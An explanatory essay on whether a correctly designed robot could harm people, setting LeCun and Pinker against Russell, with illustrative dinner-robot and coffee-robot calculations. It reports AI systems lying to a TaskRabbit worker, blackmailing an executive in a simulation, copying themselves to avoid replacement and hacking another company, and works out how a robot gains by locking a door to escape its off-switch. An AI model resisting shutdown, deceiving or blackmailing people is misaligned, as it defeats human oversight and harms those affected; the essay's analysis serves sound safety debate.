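# Would a correctly designed robot have any reason to harm people? The case for careful design and the case that design errors are the main danger

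## What does each side claim?

Researchers in artificial intelligence have disagreed for decades about whether a correctly designed robot could harm people. "Robot" here means any machine that senses, chooses and acts, including a mechanical arm in a factory and a software agent that books flights or edits code. One camp holds that such a machine has only the goals its builders give it, so the fear of rebellious robots is confused. The other camp replies that its worry has always been machines that pursue incomplete goals very effectively, not machines that rebel.

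The practical question is how far good design can replace an off-switch, meaning any way for a person to halt a system. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), no single button can stop a powerful AI system, because it runs across many computers. Instead, it reports, AI companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour and halt agents.

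### The two arguments

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who for years led AI research at Facebook's parent company Meta, and Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, are among the best-known people who trust design. In steps, the careful-design argument runs:

1. A machine has only the goals that people give it.
2. Competent people would not give a machine harmful goals.
3. So a correctly designed robot has no reason to harm anyone.
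4. So an off-switch on such a robot guards against little.

The argument's opening steps appear in print. In their 2019 Scientific American essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence supplies the means to reach goals but not the goals, and a machine that did not evolve has no survival instinct, so its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". LeCun put the second step more bluntly in an online exchange reproduced in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, writing that dangerous machines "would have to be specifically designed" to be dangerous and that we will "obviously" design them not to be. The step about the off-switch is a reconstruction. Zador and LeCun do not discuss switches in their essay, and LeCun elsewhere relies on having one.

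Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has done most to make the opposing case known. The incomplete-objective argument runs:

1. Any objective that people write down leaves out something they care about.
2. A machine that searches hard for ways to reach the objective will exploit the omission.
3. So a machine can do serious harm with no malice in it and no fault in its workings.

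In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell describes what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He criticizes this model as "simply bad engineering", arguing that people cannot specify the objective completely and correctly, and cannot foresee what a highly capable machine will do with an incorrect one.

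The two arguments differ over what counts as a harmful goal. A goal can be harmful because it aims at harm, as with a weapon, or because pursuing it causes damage that nobody wrote into it. Competent people will mostly avoid building the first kind by mistake, but it is much less obvious that they can recognise the second.

### A robot that cooks dinner

Suppose a family buys a robot that makes dinner. Its *objective*, what it is meant to achieve, is a score that its planning software makes as high as it can. The score adds points for nutrition and subtracts points for the cost of ingredients and one point for every minute that dinner is late. A beef stew earns 60 for nutrition and loses 12 for cost and 5 for lateness, which leaves 43. The family's cat would earn only 50 for nutrition, but it would lose no points because it is free and already in the kitchen, so the software would choose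 to cook the cat.

The numbers are only for illustration. The cat example comes from Russell, who used it in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) to make a point that partly favours the other camp. He argued that manufacturers have strong commercial reasons to get this right, because a company whose robot missed the difference between a pet's sentimental and nutritional value would ruin the whole industry as well as itself.

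The missing entry for the cat is a *specification error*, a gap between the objective as written and what the designers wanted. Whether the gap matters depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard the system searches for whatever scores highest. A robot that picks from fifty recipes in a cookbook will never cook the cat, so tests would find nothing wrong with it. If the cookbook is replaced with a planner that considers everything edible in the house, and the scoring stays the same, the robot will cook the cat.

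Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, stated the problem in general form. If *n* variables describe the state of the household and the score depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, a system that maximises the score will often push the remaining *n − k* variables to extreme values. The score doesn't limit those variables, so if moving one of them gains even a fraction of a point elsewhere, the best plan moves it as far as the robot can. The dinner robot loses points for lateness and none for swinging its arm fast near a toddler, so its best plan runs the arm at the limit of the motors. Russell's "often" is accurate because some variables, such as the colour of the napkins, have no bearing on the score, and the robot may well leave them alone. The trouble comes from variables that affect the score, do not appear in it, and matter to people.

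A designer can respond by adding a *safeguard term*, a part of the objective that forbids or penalises a harm. A thousand-point penalty for hurting a pet would protect the cat, and a speed limit near people would protect the toddler. Each added term addresses a harm that somebody has thought of.

The *off-switch* is a button on the robot's back. It helps if someone in the kitchen sees what is happening in time and can reach the button, and if the robot does not stop them from pressing it. Russell's example of a robot that would stop them is one whose only task is to fetch coffee, because it cannot do that once it is switched off.

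The kitchen robot could cause harm in three ways, and the dispute is hard to follow without distinguishing them. It could have a motive to harm, with hurting someone as its goal. It could harm as a means to another goal, as when it kills the cat to make a better dinner. Or it could harm by accident, as when its fast arm strikes a child whom the sensors missed, which adds nothing to its score.

Almost nobody in this debate believes that robots would harm people out of malice. Russell called the Hollywood theory of spontaneously evil machines "just silly" and, in a set of lecture slides, listed "spontaneous malevolence" among the popular misconceptions. John McGinnis, a law professor whose paper Business Insider's *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse* quotes, thought the main problem was indifference to human welfare and that it was probably manageable. There is also little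 disagreement in principle about accidents. The Conversation's *Robots can't kill you* (2015), a comment on a factory accident, traced bad programming and poor design back to human error and warned against blaming the robot. That is a sound point about blame, but it does not help the injured worker.

The two sides disagree about harm as a means to a goal. If "reason" in the careful-design argument means a motive, both sides nearly agree that a well-made robot has no reason to harm anyone. If it also covers harm as a means, the dinner robot had a reason to kill the cat, because doing so earned it seven points.

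### Three meanings of "designed correctly"

The phrase "designed correctly" hides a similar ambiguity. People use it in at least three ways, and the careful-design argument changes character with each.

"Correctly designed" can mean harmless by definition. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 article in Popular Science, Pinker borrowed a remark from Russell himself that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, they just call it building bridges. Likewise, Pinker went on, AI that is beneficial rather than dangerous is simply AI. This is a reasonable standard for the profession but an empty argument, because a robot that hurts someone would no longer count as correctly designed, so no injury could disprove the claim. The definition also doesn't help a family choose a dinner robot.

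"Correctly designed" can mean built as specified, with no fault in the code or the hardware. LeCun leans this way in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview in which he proposed to hard-wire certain objectives so that a system, "by construction", cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. Under this meaning the general claim is false, because the dinner robot meets its specification and still harms a pet. LeCun would put guardrails into the specification, and one about pets would have prevented this, but the guarantee covers only the harms the guardrails cover.

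"Correctly designed" can also mean built with competent care. This is the version worth arguing about, because evidence can count for or against it. Pinker described AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in increments, design to satisfy many conditions at once, test before use and keep adjusting. LeCun compares AI to aviation, and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a conference summary, reports his view that major harm is extremely unlikely when engineers build the systems properly. The aviation record supports both sides. Careful engineering made airliners very safe, but TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview pointing out that the trial and error behind that safety killed thousands of passengers. The comparison is reassuring only if early AI failures are also small enough for people to survive and learn from.

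In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker gives another reason to trust careful design. He calls stories of literal-minded machines "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine clever enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what its owners meant. He argues that the ability to balance conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install it.

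Russell answered the point about stupidity in a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had made a similar one. He argued that a machine may know its plan causes people problems, but this knowledge changes nothing if those problems do not appear in its objective. The dinner robot could understand how families feel about cats and still score the cat at 50. This seems right for a machine with a fixed score. It has less force against a machine whose objective is to do what people mean by their instructions, since understanding their meaning better would directly raise its score. Pinker's point about testing is harder to dismiss. Sensible engineers would test the powerful planner before selling it, though they would have to think of the risk to the cat in order to test for it.

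Once the ambiguities are resolved, two questions remain. The first is whether competent, careful design produces harmless robots, and the second is whether anyone can know that a particular robot is harmless before it goes to work. One careful team might build a harmless robot but be unable to prove it, while another builds a harmful one that passes all the same tests. A buyer who cannot tell the two robots apart has reason to want an off-switch on both.

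### From Asimov to Russell

Isaac Asimov's science-fiction story "Runaround" (1942) anticipated the dispute by setting out Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Zador and LeCun cite the First Law approvingly, as a recognition that people get to choose a machine's goals.

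Asimov spent much of his career writing about how the laws go wrong. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep rushing into mild radiation to rescue workers who are in no danger, and ruin themselves doing it. Their makers therefore delete the clause that forbids letting a person come to harm through inaction. The shortened law lets a robot drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight, and then decide not to. In *The Naked Sun*, a detective points out that a robot can poison someone if nobody has told it what is in the bottle. Robots on the planet Solaria obey the First Law but count only people with a Solarian accent as human. These plots are not evidence about how real machines behave, but they show how a short, sensible-sounding rule depends on definitions and knowledge that the rule does not supply.

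Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), treated the worry as an engineering problem rather than a subject for fiction. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with a popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people who held this belief also inferred that a machine must always remain open to human interference. This reasoning closely resembles the careful-design argument, and Wiener rejected it entirely. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer with tactics he had not foreseen.

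He added that people may understand what a fast machine is doing only long after it has finished, and so "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival, because the games' rules for victory do not match what the country wants.

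Wiener famously warned people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning applied to machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started them, because the action is too fast and too irrevocable. Writers who quote the warning often pass quickly over this condition. It shows that Wiener treated design and intervention as partial substitutes, because the purpose has to be closer to perfect when people are less able to step in.

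Russell quoted that sentence in 2016. Wiener thought people lose control because they are slow, but Russell argued that a capable machine may take control away, since it will fail at its objective if someone switches it off. His remedy is also a design change. Instead of giving machines a fixed objective, he would build them to be uncertain about what people value and to learn it by watching what people choose.

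### Who relies on the off-switch?

People who trust design tend to rely on off-switches, while people who distrust it tend to dismiss them. LeCun and Pinker both trust design, and both assume that people can stop the machines they build. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that LeCun called talk of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" at a press event in Paris. Part of his reassurance was that any such system would still "run on a data center somewhere with an off switch". Pinker recalls that an astronaut in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* disables the murderous computer HAL with a screwdriver. He replies to the idea of a malevolent machine that nobody can tamper with by saying that people should not build one.

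Russell is less confident in the off switch. He compared "just switch it off" to the advice that one can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. He argues that a switch on a highly capable machine works only if the machine's objective gives it no reason to defeat it.

Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, takes a position between the two sides. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, he argued that a robot needs some drive to preserve itself, if only to avoid expensive damage, and that a properly built drive need not endanger anyone. He also conceded that errors in software or reasoning could disable the conditions that restrain this drive, and that people may create minds they cannot truly predict.

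The view that a well-designed robot needs no off switch goes further than LeCun and Pinker do. The argument is that if a robot never does harm, every use of the switch interrupts something useful, and the switch only gives careless or hostile people a way to stop good work. This reasoning holds if the robot is harmless and its owners know it is. Owners who don't know this can't tell whether switching the robot off would be a mistake or would prevent harm.

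## Why might a robot have no reason to harm anyone?

The strongest case for trusting a well-designed robot is that robots did not evolve, and evolution gave animals the dangerous motives that make them fight, hoard and cling to life.

### The argument from evolution

Zador and LeCun gave the best-known version of this argument in their 2019 essay for Scientific American. In full, it runs:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
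2. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate others, because natural selection favoured ancestors that did. Even very simple animals have such goals as instincts.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So AI systems have no instinct to survive or dominate, however intelligent they become.
5. So a robot will not decide of its own accord to turn on people.

Zador and LeCun think people find it hard to accept that a robot might have no reason to harm anyone because of how humans evolved. Among violent primates, intelligence helped individuals rise in rank and have offspring, so we tend to assume that intelligence and ambition go together. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. They still expect people to use AI as a weapon, and they list economic disruption and failures in life-critical systems among its real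 risks.

The first step of the argument is sound. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's score, the same search that found winning moves will find ways to lose.

The move from the third step to the fourth is weaker, because something other than evolution might produce a survival drive. Pinker joked in Popular Science that jet planes outfly eagles, yet nobody expects them to swoop down and seize our cattle. His point is that engineers gave planes the eagle's ability to fly without its drive to hunt. But planes also show that a trait can have more than one origin, since birds evolved flight and engineers built it into planes.

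The argument works better as a challenge to those who expect a robot to have a survival drive. They should say where the drive would come from. Critics have suggested that developers and markets might breed one, or that machines might copy one from people. They have also suggested instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on.

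### What the elephants show

Zador and LeCun support their argument with examples of animal behavior. Female Asian elephants, they write, live in tightly cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans are largely solitary. The females do not seek dominance, but the males occasionally fight over females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

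Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, yet males fight far more, so intelligence alone can't explain the fighting. This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence always brings a desire to dominate.

The animal comparison supports only a limited claim, because Zador and LeCun offer a few observations about two kinds of animal and no data for their remark about human power-seekers. Their observations also concern dominance rather than survival. A female elephant that never competes for rank will still defend herself against a tiger. Every animal in the comparison evolved and has a survival instinct, so the comparison can't show how an intelligent being would behave without one. Survival matters more than dominance for an off-switch, because a robot with no interest in ruling anyone might still stop its owner from turning it off.

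### Pinker and Boudry on projection

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argued that people who fear AI project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his later Popular Science piece, he suggested that a machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for humans to eat. He thought it bizarre to suppose that roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went along, using the same common sense that went into table saws and food processors. He also asked why an intelligent machine would want to disable those safeguards.

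This reassurance depended partly on AI progressing slowly. In 2015 Pinker called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and expected engineers to have plenty of time to learn from small steps. That expectation now looks wrong. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes how OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. Faster progress weakens Pinker's point about safeguards, because engineers need time to find out what goes wrong, but it doesn't affect his point about motives.

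In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL overhears the crew planning to disconnect it and starts killing them. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher at Ghent University, thinks audiences find this natural because they would fear death in HAL's place (*Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, Human Progress, 2026). Evolved creatures have the goal of staying alive in almost every situation, but a chess program's goal covers only one game or even one move. No chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate.

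Boudry wants designers to give more capable systems limited goals, which a system would pursue only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. He suggests an explicit clause that sets a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. He also rejects Asimov's Third Law, on self-protection, because he thinks an AI should be indifferent to an authorised shutdown.

The chess program is goal-directed software that does not protect itself, but it also has no way to do so. None of its moves affects the power supply, and it has no information about the plug. We therefore can't tell from this example whether it doesn't protect itself because its goal is limited or because it lacks options. A robot with arms and a planner that takes its own battery into account would be a better test.

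Boudry's recommendation is sensible, but it takes care to carry out. Suppose the dinner robot's beef stew is 68 minutes late, so its score has fallen to −20. A clause that sets the score to zero for resisting shutdown would then give the robot 20 points for blocking the switch. A designer who noticed this could use a large penalty instead.

### From "no drive" to "no reason"

These arguments give good reason to believe that a robot has no built-in drive to harm anyone. But "no reason to harm" is a stronger claim, as the dinner robot showed. It also assumes that harming people will never help a robot do what its builders asked, and the history of evolution is not evidence for or against that assumption.

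Pinker and Boudry also put much effort into explaining why people fear machines. Their explanation may well be right, but it does not show that the fear is mistaken. For example, a dog may still bite a man who fears dogs because one bit him as a child.

In a post that a commenter reproduced under *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, LeCun also called it preposterous to think that intelligent systems will inevitably want to take over, or will destroy humanity "through negligence". He is right that neither outcome is inevitable. But negligence doesn't require a drive, so the absence of evolved instincts can't rule it out.

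He told Forlini that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. If he is right, the agents broke into another company's systems without any rebellious motive.

LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable", which fits the case for careful design. But he also thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which makes it harder to assume that the people who build powerful machines will be careful.

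### Do developers and markets breed selfish machines?

One objection to the claim that AI systems have no drive to survive is that they go through a kind of selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this selection will make them selfish. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems seem to meet all three, because rival models differ, companies keep the successful ones, and new versions inherit features from old ones. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between states to favour agents that deceive people and seek power.

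Boudry answered him in *The Selfish Machine?*, written with Simon Friederich, a philosopher at the University of Groningen. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet the conditions too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing.

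Boudry and Friederich treat control over reproduction as the main question. Selection resembles domestication when people decide which individuals reproduce, and it becomes blind when a population escapes that control and goes feral. House cats are a borderline case, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated by this standard. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release after GPT-4, which did not produce its successor by copying itself and competing in the wild. But domestication does not guarantee safety, since breeders have deliberately produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

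Selection among AI systems would become blind if they copied themselves without supervision, varied from copy to copy, and competed for computing time and money. All three conditions matter. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves but do not mutate, so natural selection has little variation to act on. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if all three conditions are met, AI systems may come to seek dominance and resist shutdown. In his HAL essay, Boudry says self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

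Markets are a harder case, because competition can produce results that no company wants. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where competition made flying safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar case for nuclear power.

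Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from nuclear reactors and aircraft. A nuclear reactor fails in a limited number of well-understood ways, while a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in far more ways than regulators can list in advance. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand the insides of AI systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. But potato breeders sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and got a poisonous crop, so the example is only partly reassuring.

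Boudry and Friederich's argument works well against the idea that competition by itself breeds selfishness. The harder problem is that people can select only for "external and visible characters", a remark of Darwin's that Boudry and Friederich quote. Developers who test behaviour will tend to remove the selfishness that shows up in tests and miss the rest. Boudry and Friederich answer that a machine that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how the trait arose.

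That is a fair reply about deception, but selecting for useful traits may also bring unwanted ones. Customers want agents that finish long jobs despite obstacles. A developer who selects for persistence might also get an agent that keeps going when someone tries to interrupt it, even though no one selected for selfishness. Boudry and Friederich's conclusion holds as long as developers' criteria are unrelated or opposed to those of blind selection, but both may favour persistence.

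In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) describes the paper as a somewhat competitive collaboration, because Friederich was much more worried about AI than he was. By the end, Friederich was less worried about evolution but still worried about other dangers, and Boudry took evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Boudry also admits that domestication leaves traces of the wild animal. After thousands of years of breeding, dogs still resist going to the vet, and cattle still kick when distressed. Robots have no wild ancestors, but many current AI systems inherit something from people.

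### Motives copied from people

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and many software agents, learn by predicting text, mostly written by people. That text includes many characters who lie, take revenge and beg for their lives. A model that can continue any kind of human writing can continue this kind too, so it can reproduce the behaviour of a creature that fears death even though the model did not evolve.

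Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives the example of a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told audiences, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a captcha, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and in Harari's telling the lie worked. Harari left out that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, and told it to call itself Mary Brown. The model did invent the impairment. But the internet is full of complaints about how hard captchas are for people with poor sight, so this was a likely thing for Mary Brown to say, and the model needed no wish to deceive in order to say it.

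Boudry explains a more alarming case in the same way. In a simulation, Anthropic's model Claude handled email for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it. It also found evidence that he was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry thinks the model was continuing a story in which almost every detail pointed towards blackmail. The emails even included colleagues who mourned the coming shutdown as if a friend were about to die. On this role-play reading, the model threatened the executive because the scene led it to, not because it had a lasting goal.

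The model's behaviour should change with the script if it was playing a role, but persist across many different scripts if it has a goal of its own. In the first case, designers can reduce the danger by controlling what the model reads.

Even if the role-play reading is right, an agent that is only acting can still harm the person it blackmails. Boudry himself says that this kind of imitation is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account. Real executives also have affairs and replace software, so an agent could come across the same cues in a real inbox.

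LeCun believes that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, which describes a podcast interview with him. His main complaint in the interview is that they cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions. This fault is different from imitation, because a model that copied no human vice could still do damage it failed to foresee. LeCun would rather build systems around a world model, which predicts the result of an action so that the system can plan (Brown University, 2026).

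LeCun is nevertheless relaxed about existing models. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, portrays him as agreeing that models of this type are uncontrollable but thinking them too weak to be a threat. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he told journalists in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further) so that they don't give dangerous answers. These views are consistent if "unsafe" means that nobody can guarantee how a model will behave, rather than that it will cause a catastrophe. His 2019 argument therefore can't show on its own that language models are safe, since a machine can lack an evolved instinct and still be unsafe.

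### Can a machine work out that it needs to survive?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, thinks machines can acquire a survival goal without evolution or imitation. In a London lecture in July 2025, he described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers were going to replace it. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down".

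Quanta Magazine compared the story with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it company emails that explained why the company was shutting it down and how it might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's published safety information for Claude 4. He then argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

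The story is weak evidence that a chatbot spontaneously wants to live, because people supplied both the goal and the urgency. But the instructions Quanta quotes are about renewable energy, not survival. Copying itself was a way to keep working on its assigned goal, which is close to what Hinton's general argument predicts. Role-play can also explain the behaviour, since the emails nearly scripted it.

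Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the general argument. She says that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone leads to extreme behaviour. It is less decisive for machines, because a person who fetches coffee also cares about many other things, and a robot cares about them only if its designers managed to include them. Mitchell also warns that AI systems with access to a bank account could do catastrophic damage even if they are only role-playing.

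Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, argues that a system can care about surviving only if it has something like a living body, which must constantly maintain itself and could fail. He imagines a robot that loses its skills if it doesn't use them but overheats when it does. Such a robot would put its own existence first and might refuse a job that was too risky. On this view, a machine can't derive survival as a subgoal from a goal like fetching coffee, and today's language models do not care whether they continue to exist.

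Di Paolo may be right about caring, but Hinton's argument does not depend on a robot caring whether it exists. Russell's coffee robot would have a reason to block its off-switch either way.

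## Can a harmless goal give a robot a reason to do harm?

Russell's coffee robot was at the centre of a public argument in September 2019, when LeCun posted his essay with Zador on Facebook. A reader named Elliot Olds objected that the essay missed the main worry, which is that power and survival help with almost any goal. Russell and Zador joined in, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, acted as a kind of moderator. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread, a rare case of the two camps answering each other directly.

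In the version of the example Russell gave there, a person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button. Russell called this a "simple mathematical observation", and it can be checked with a short calculation.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell framed his example as a Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard way to describe a problem that unfolds in steps. An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward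 on average. A *discount rate* sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

Russell gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Bringing the coffee is worth 1 and nothing else has any value. On its way, the robot passes a person who will switch it off with probability 0.01. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it disables the person first, it delivers the coffee for certain and gets 1. Under the optimal policy, the robot therefore attacks the person to raise its expected value by 0.01.

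A designer can prevent this with a safeguard term that subtracts points for harming anyone. Any penalty above 0.01 makes the attack worth less than 0.99, so the robot leaves the person alone. But suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door behind it, which takes 0.001 off its score for lost time. The person then can't reach the switch, and no penalty applies because nobody gets hurt.

| What the robot does | Expected score |
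|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.99 |
| Disables the person, with no penalty for harm | 1 |
| Disables the person, with a penalty of 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Locks the door | 0.999 |

The safeguard term has stopped the violence, but the robot still avoids shutdown.

The same calculation applies to other jobs and other ways of defeating the switch. If a job is worth *V* and the chance of a shutdown is *p*, the switch reduces the robot's expected score by *pV*. The robot does better to defeat the switch if it can do so in a way that loses less than *pV* and that no term in the objective forbids. The motive is therefore weak when little is at stake and people rarely use the switch. If the person would stop the robot only once in 10,000 trips, complying is worth 0.9999 and locking the door is no longer worthwhile. But people use the switch more often once they have begun to distrust a robot, and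 this robot would then have a reason to start locking doors.

Similarly, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a drive for self-preservation in AI systems is more likely to end in catastrophe if people constantly destroy those systems and replace them with better models.

The calculation applies to a robot that has information about the switch and the door and works out the plan with the highest expected score. It doesn't apply to Boudry's chess program, which has no information about its plug. Most of LeCun's replies were about whether anyone would build a robot like Russell's.

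### LeCun's and Zador's replies

LeCun pointed out that once the robot has brought the coffee, its urge to preserve itself disappears and anyone can turn it off. This is correct, because it then has nothing left to gain. But people usually want to stop a robot in the middle of a job, and a robot with a permanent job never finishes. Suppose it brings a cup every morning and values each cup at 99 per cent of the one before. If the first cup is worth 1, all the cups together are worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. A 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off for good this morning is then an expected loss of one whole cup, and a penalty of 0.02 would no longer protect anybody. LeCun's reply is therefore a good argument for Boudry's advice to give robots limited goals.

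He put more weight on safeguards, and wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build open-ended objectives into a super-intelligent machine without some safeguard terms. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to leave out the brakes.

Comparing safeguard terms to a car's brakes makes them seem more effective than they are. Brakes slow a car whatever the danger, while a safeguard term works only against the harm it names. Designers could add terms for other harms. A robot's off-switch is more like a brake, but a robot, unlike a car, could have a reason to disable it if being turned off would keep the robot from its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a further difficulty with training a system by punishing the misbehaviour trainers see. Gaining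 power often helps a system get useful results, which trainers reward, so they may end up rewarding systems that gain power without being noticed.

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, sided with LeCun. She asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values, though she conceded that getting machines to share them was still a research challenge. Russell answered that people do it all the time. LeCun then supplied an example from Facebook, his employer, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that Facebook's platform was super-powerful, though not super-smart, because it reached billions of people for hours a day, and that its designers had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun thought the story unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects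 and corrected them. The episode undermines the idea that only fools choose bad objectives, but it also shows that people can revise an objective after deployment, at least when the system does nothing to stop them.

Zador doubted that killing people would ever be the best plan. He argued that people might retaliate or build well-armed "protector robots", so an attack could stop the robot from getting the coffee. A robot too powerful to be threatened by any of this could survive in countless other ways, such as by putting a force field around its off-switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who, asked for two numbers that add up to 4, picks 642 and −638.

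Zador has a point about violence. If an attack carries a 5 per cent risk of retaliation that ends the errand, it is worth only 0.95, and the robot does better to leave the person alone. Russell answered that the attack was optimal in the problem as he had defined it. That is true, but it leaves open how many real problems are like it. He had a better answer to the force field, since a robot that nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's argument makes violence less likely only because there are easier ways to defeat the switch. In his own analogy, locking the door is closer to 2 + 2. The threat of retaliation also has limits. Cappelen and colleagues point out that deterrence works between states because each can hurt the other, and that people may have no way to deter machines vastly more powerful than themselves.

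LeCun argued that if everything else failed, a machine built solely to neutralise a rogue one would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Russell found the idea "frankly terrifying". Bengio took LeCun to mean that these specialised machines would have weapons and could have faulty objectives of their own. LeCun replied that they would be more like police officers with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

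The guard has the same reason as the coffee robot to avoid being switched off, since it can't stop any rogue machines while it is off. It also needs to recognise a rogue, and a robot that quietly locks a door may not look like one. Cappelen and colleagues accept that well-behaved AI systems might hold badly behaved ones in check, but they list ways this could fail. The two sides might fight rather than bargain, the bad systems might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and safety measures might make the good systems less capable. In that last case, a guard could meet LeCun's condition of similar resources, with as many computers as its opponent, and still be weaker.

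LeCun also argued that instrumental goals, which are useful only as steps towards something else, drive behaviour much less strongly than hard-wired ones. As evidence, he said that solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate others. But a robot that maximises its expected score has no separate, weaker motive for intermediate steps. It will give up as much to defeat the switch as it expects to lose if the switch stays working, whether that is a hundredth of a cup or a whole one.

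### What remained in dispute

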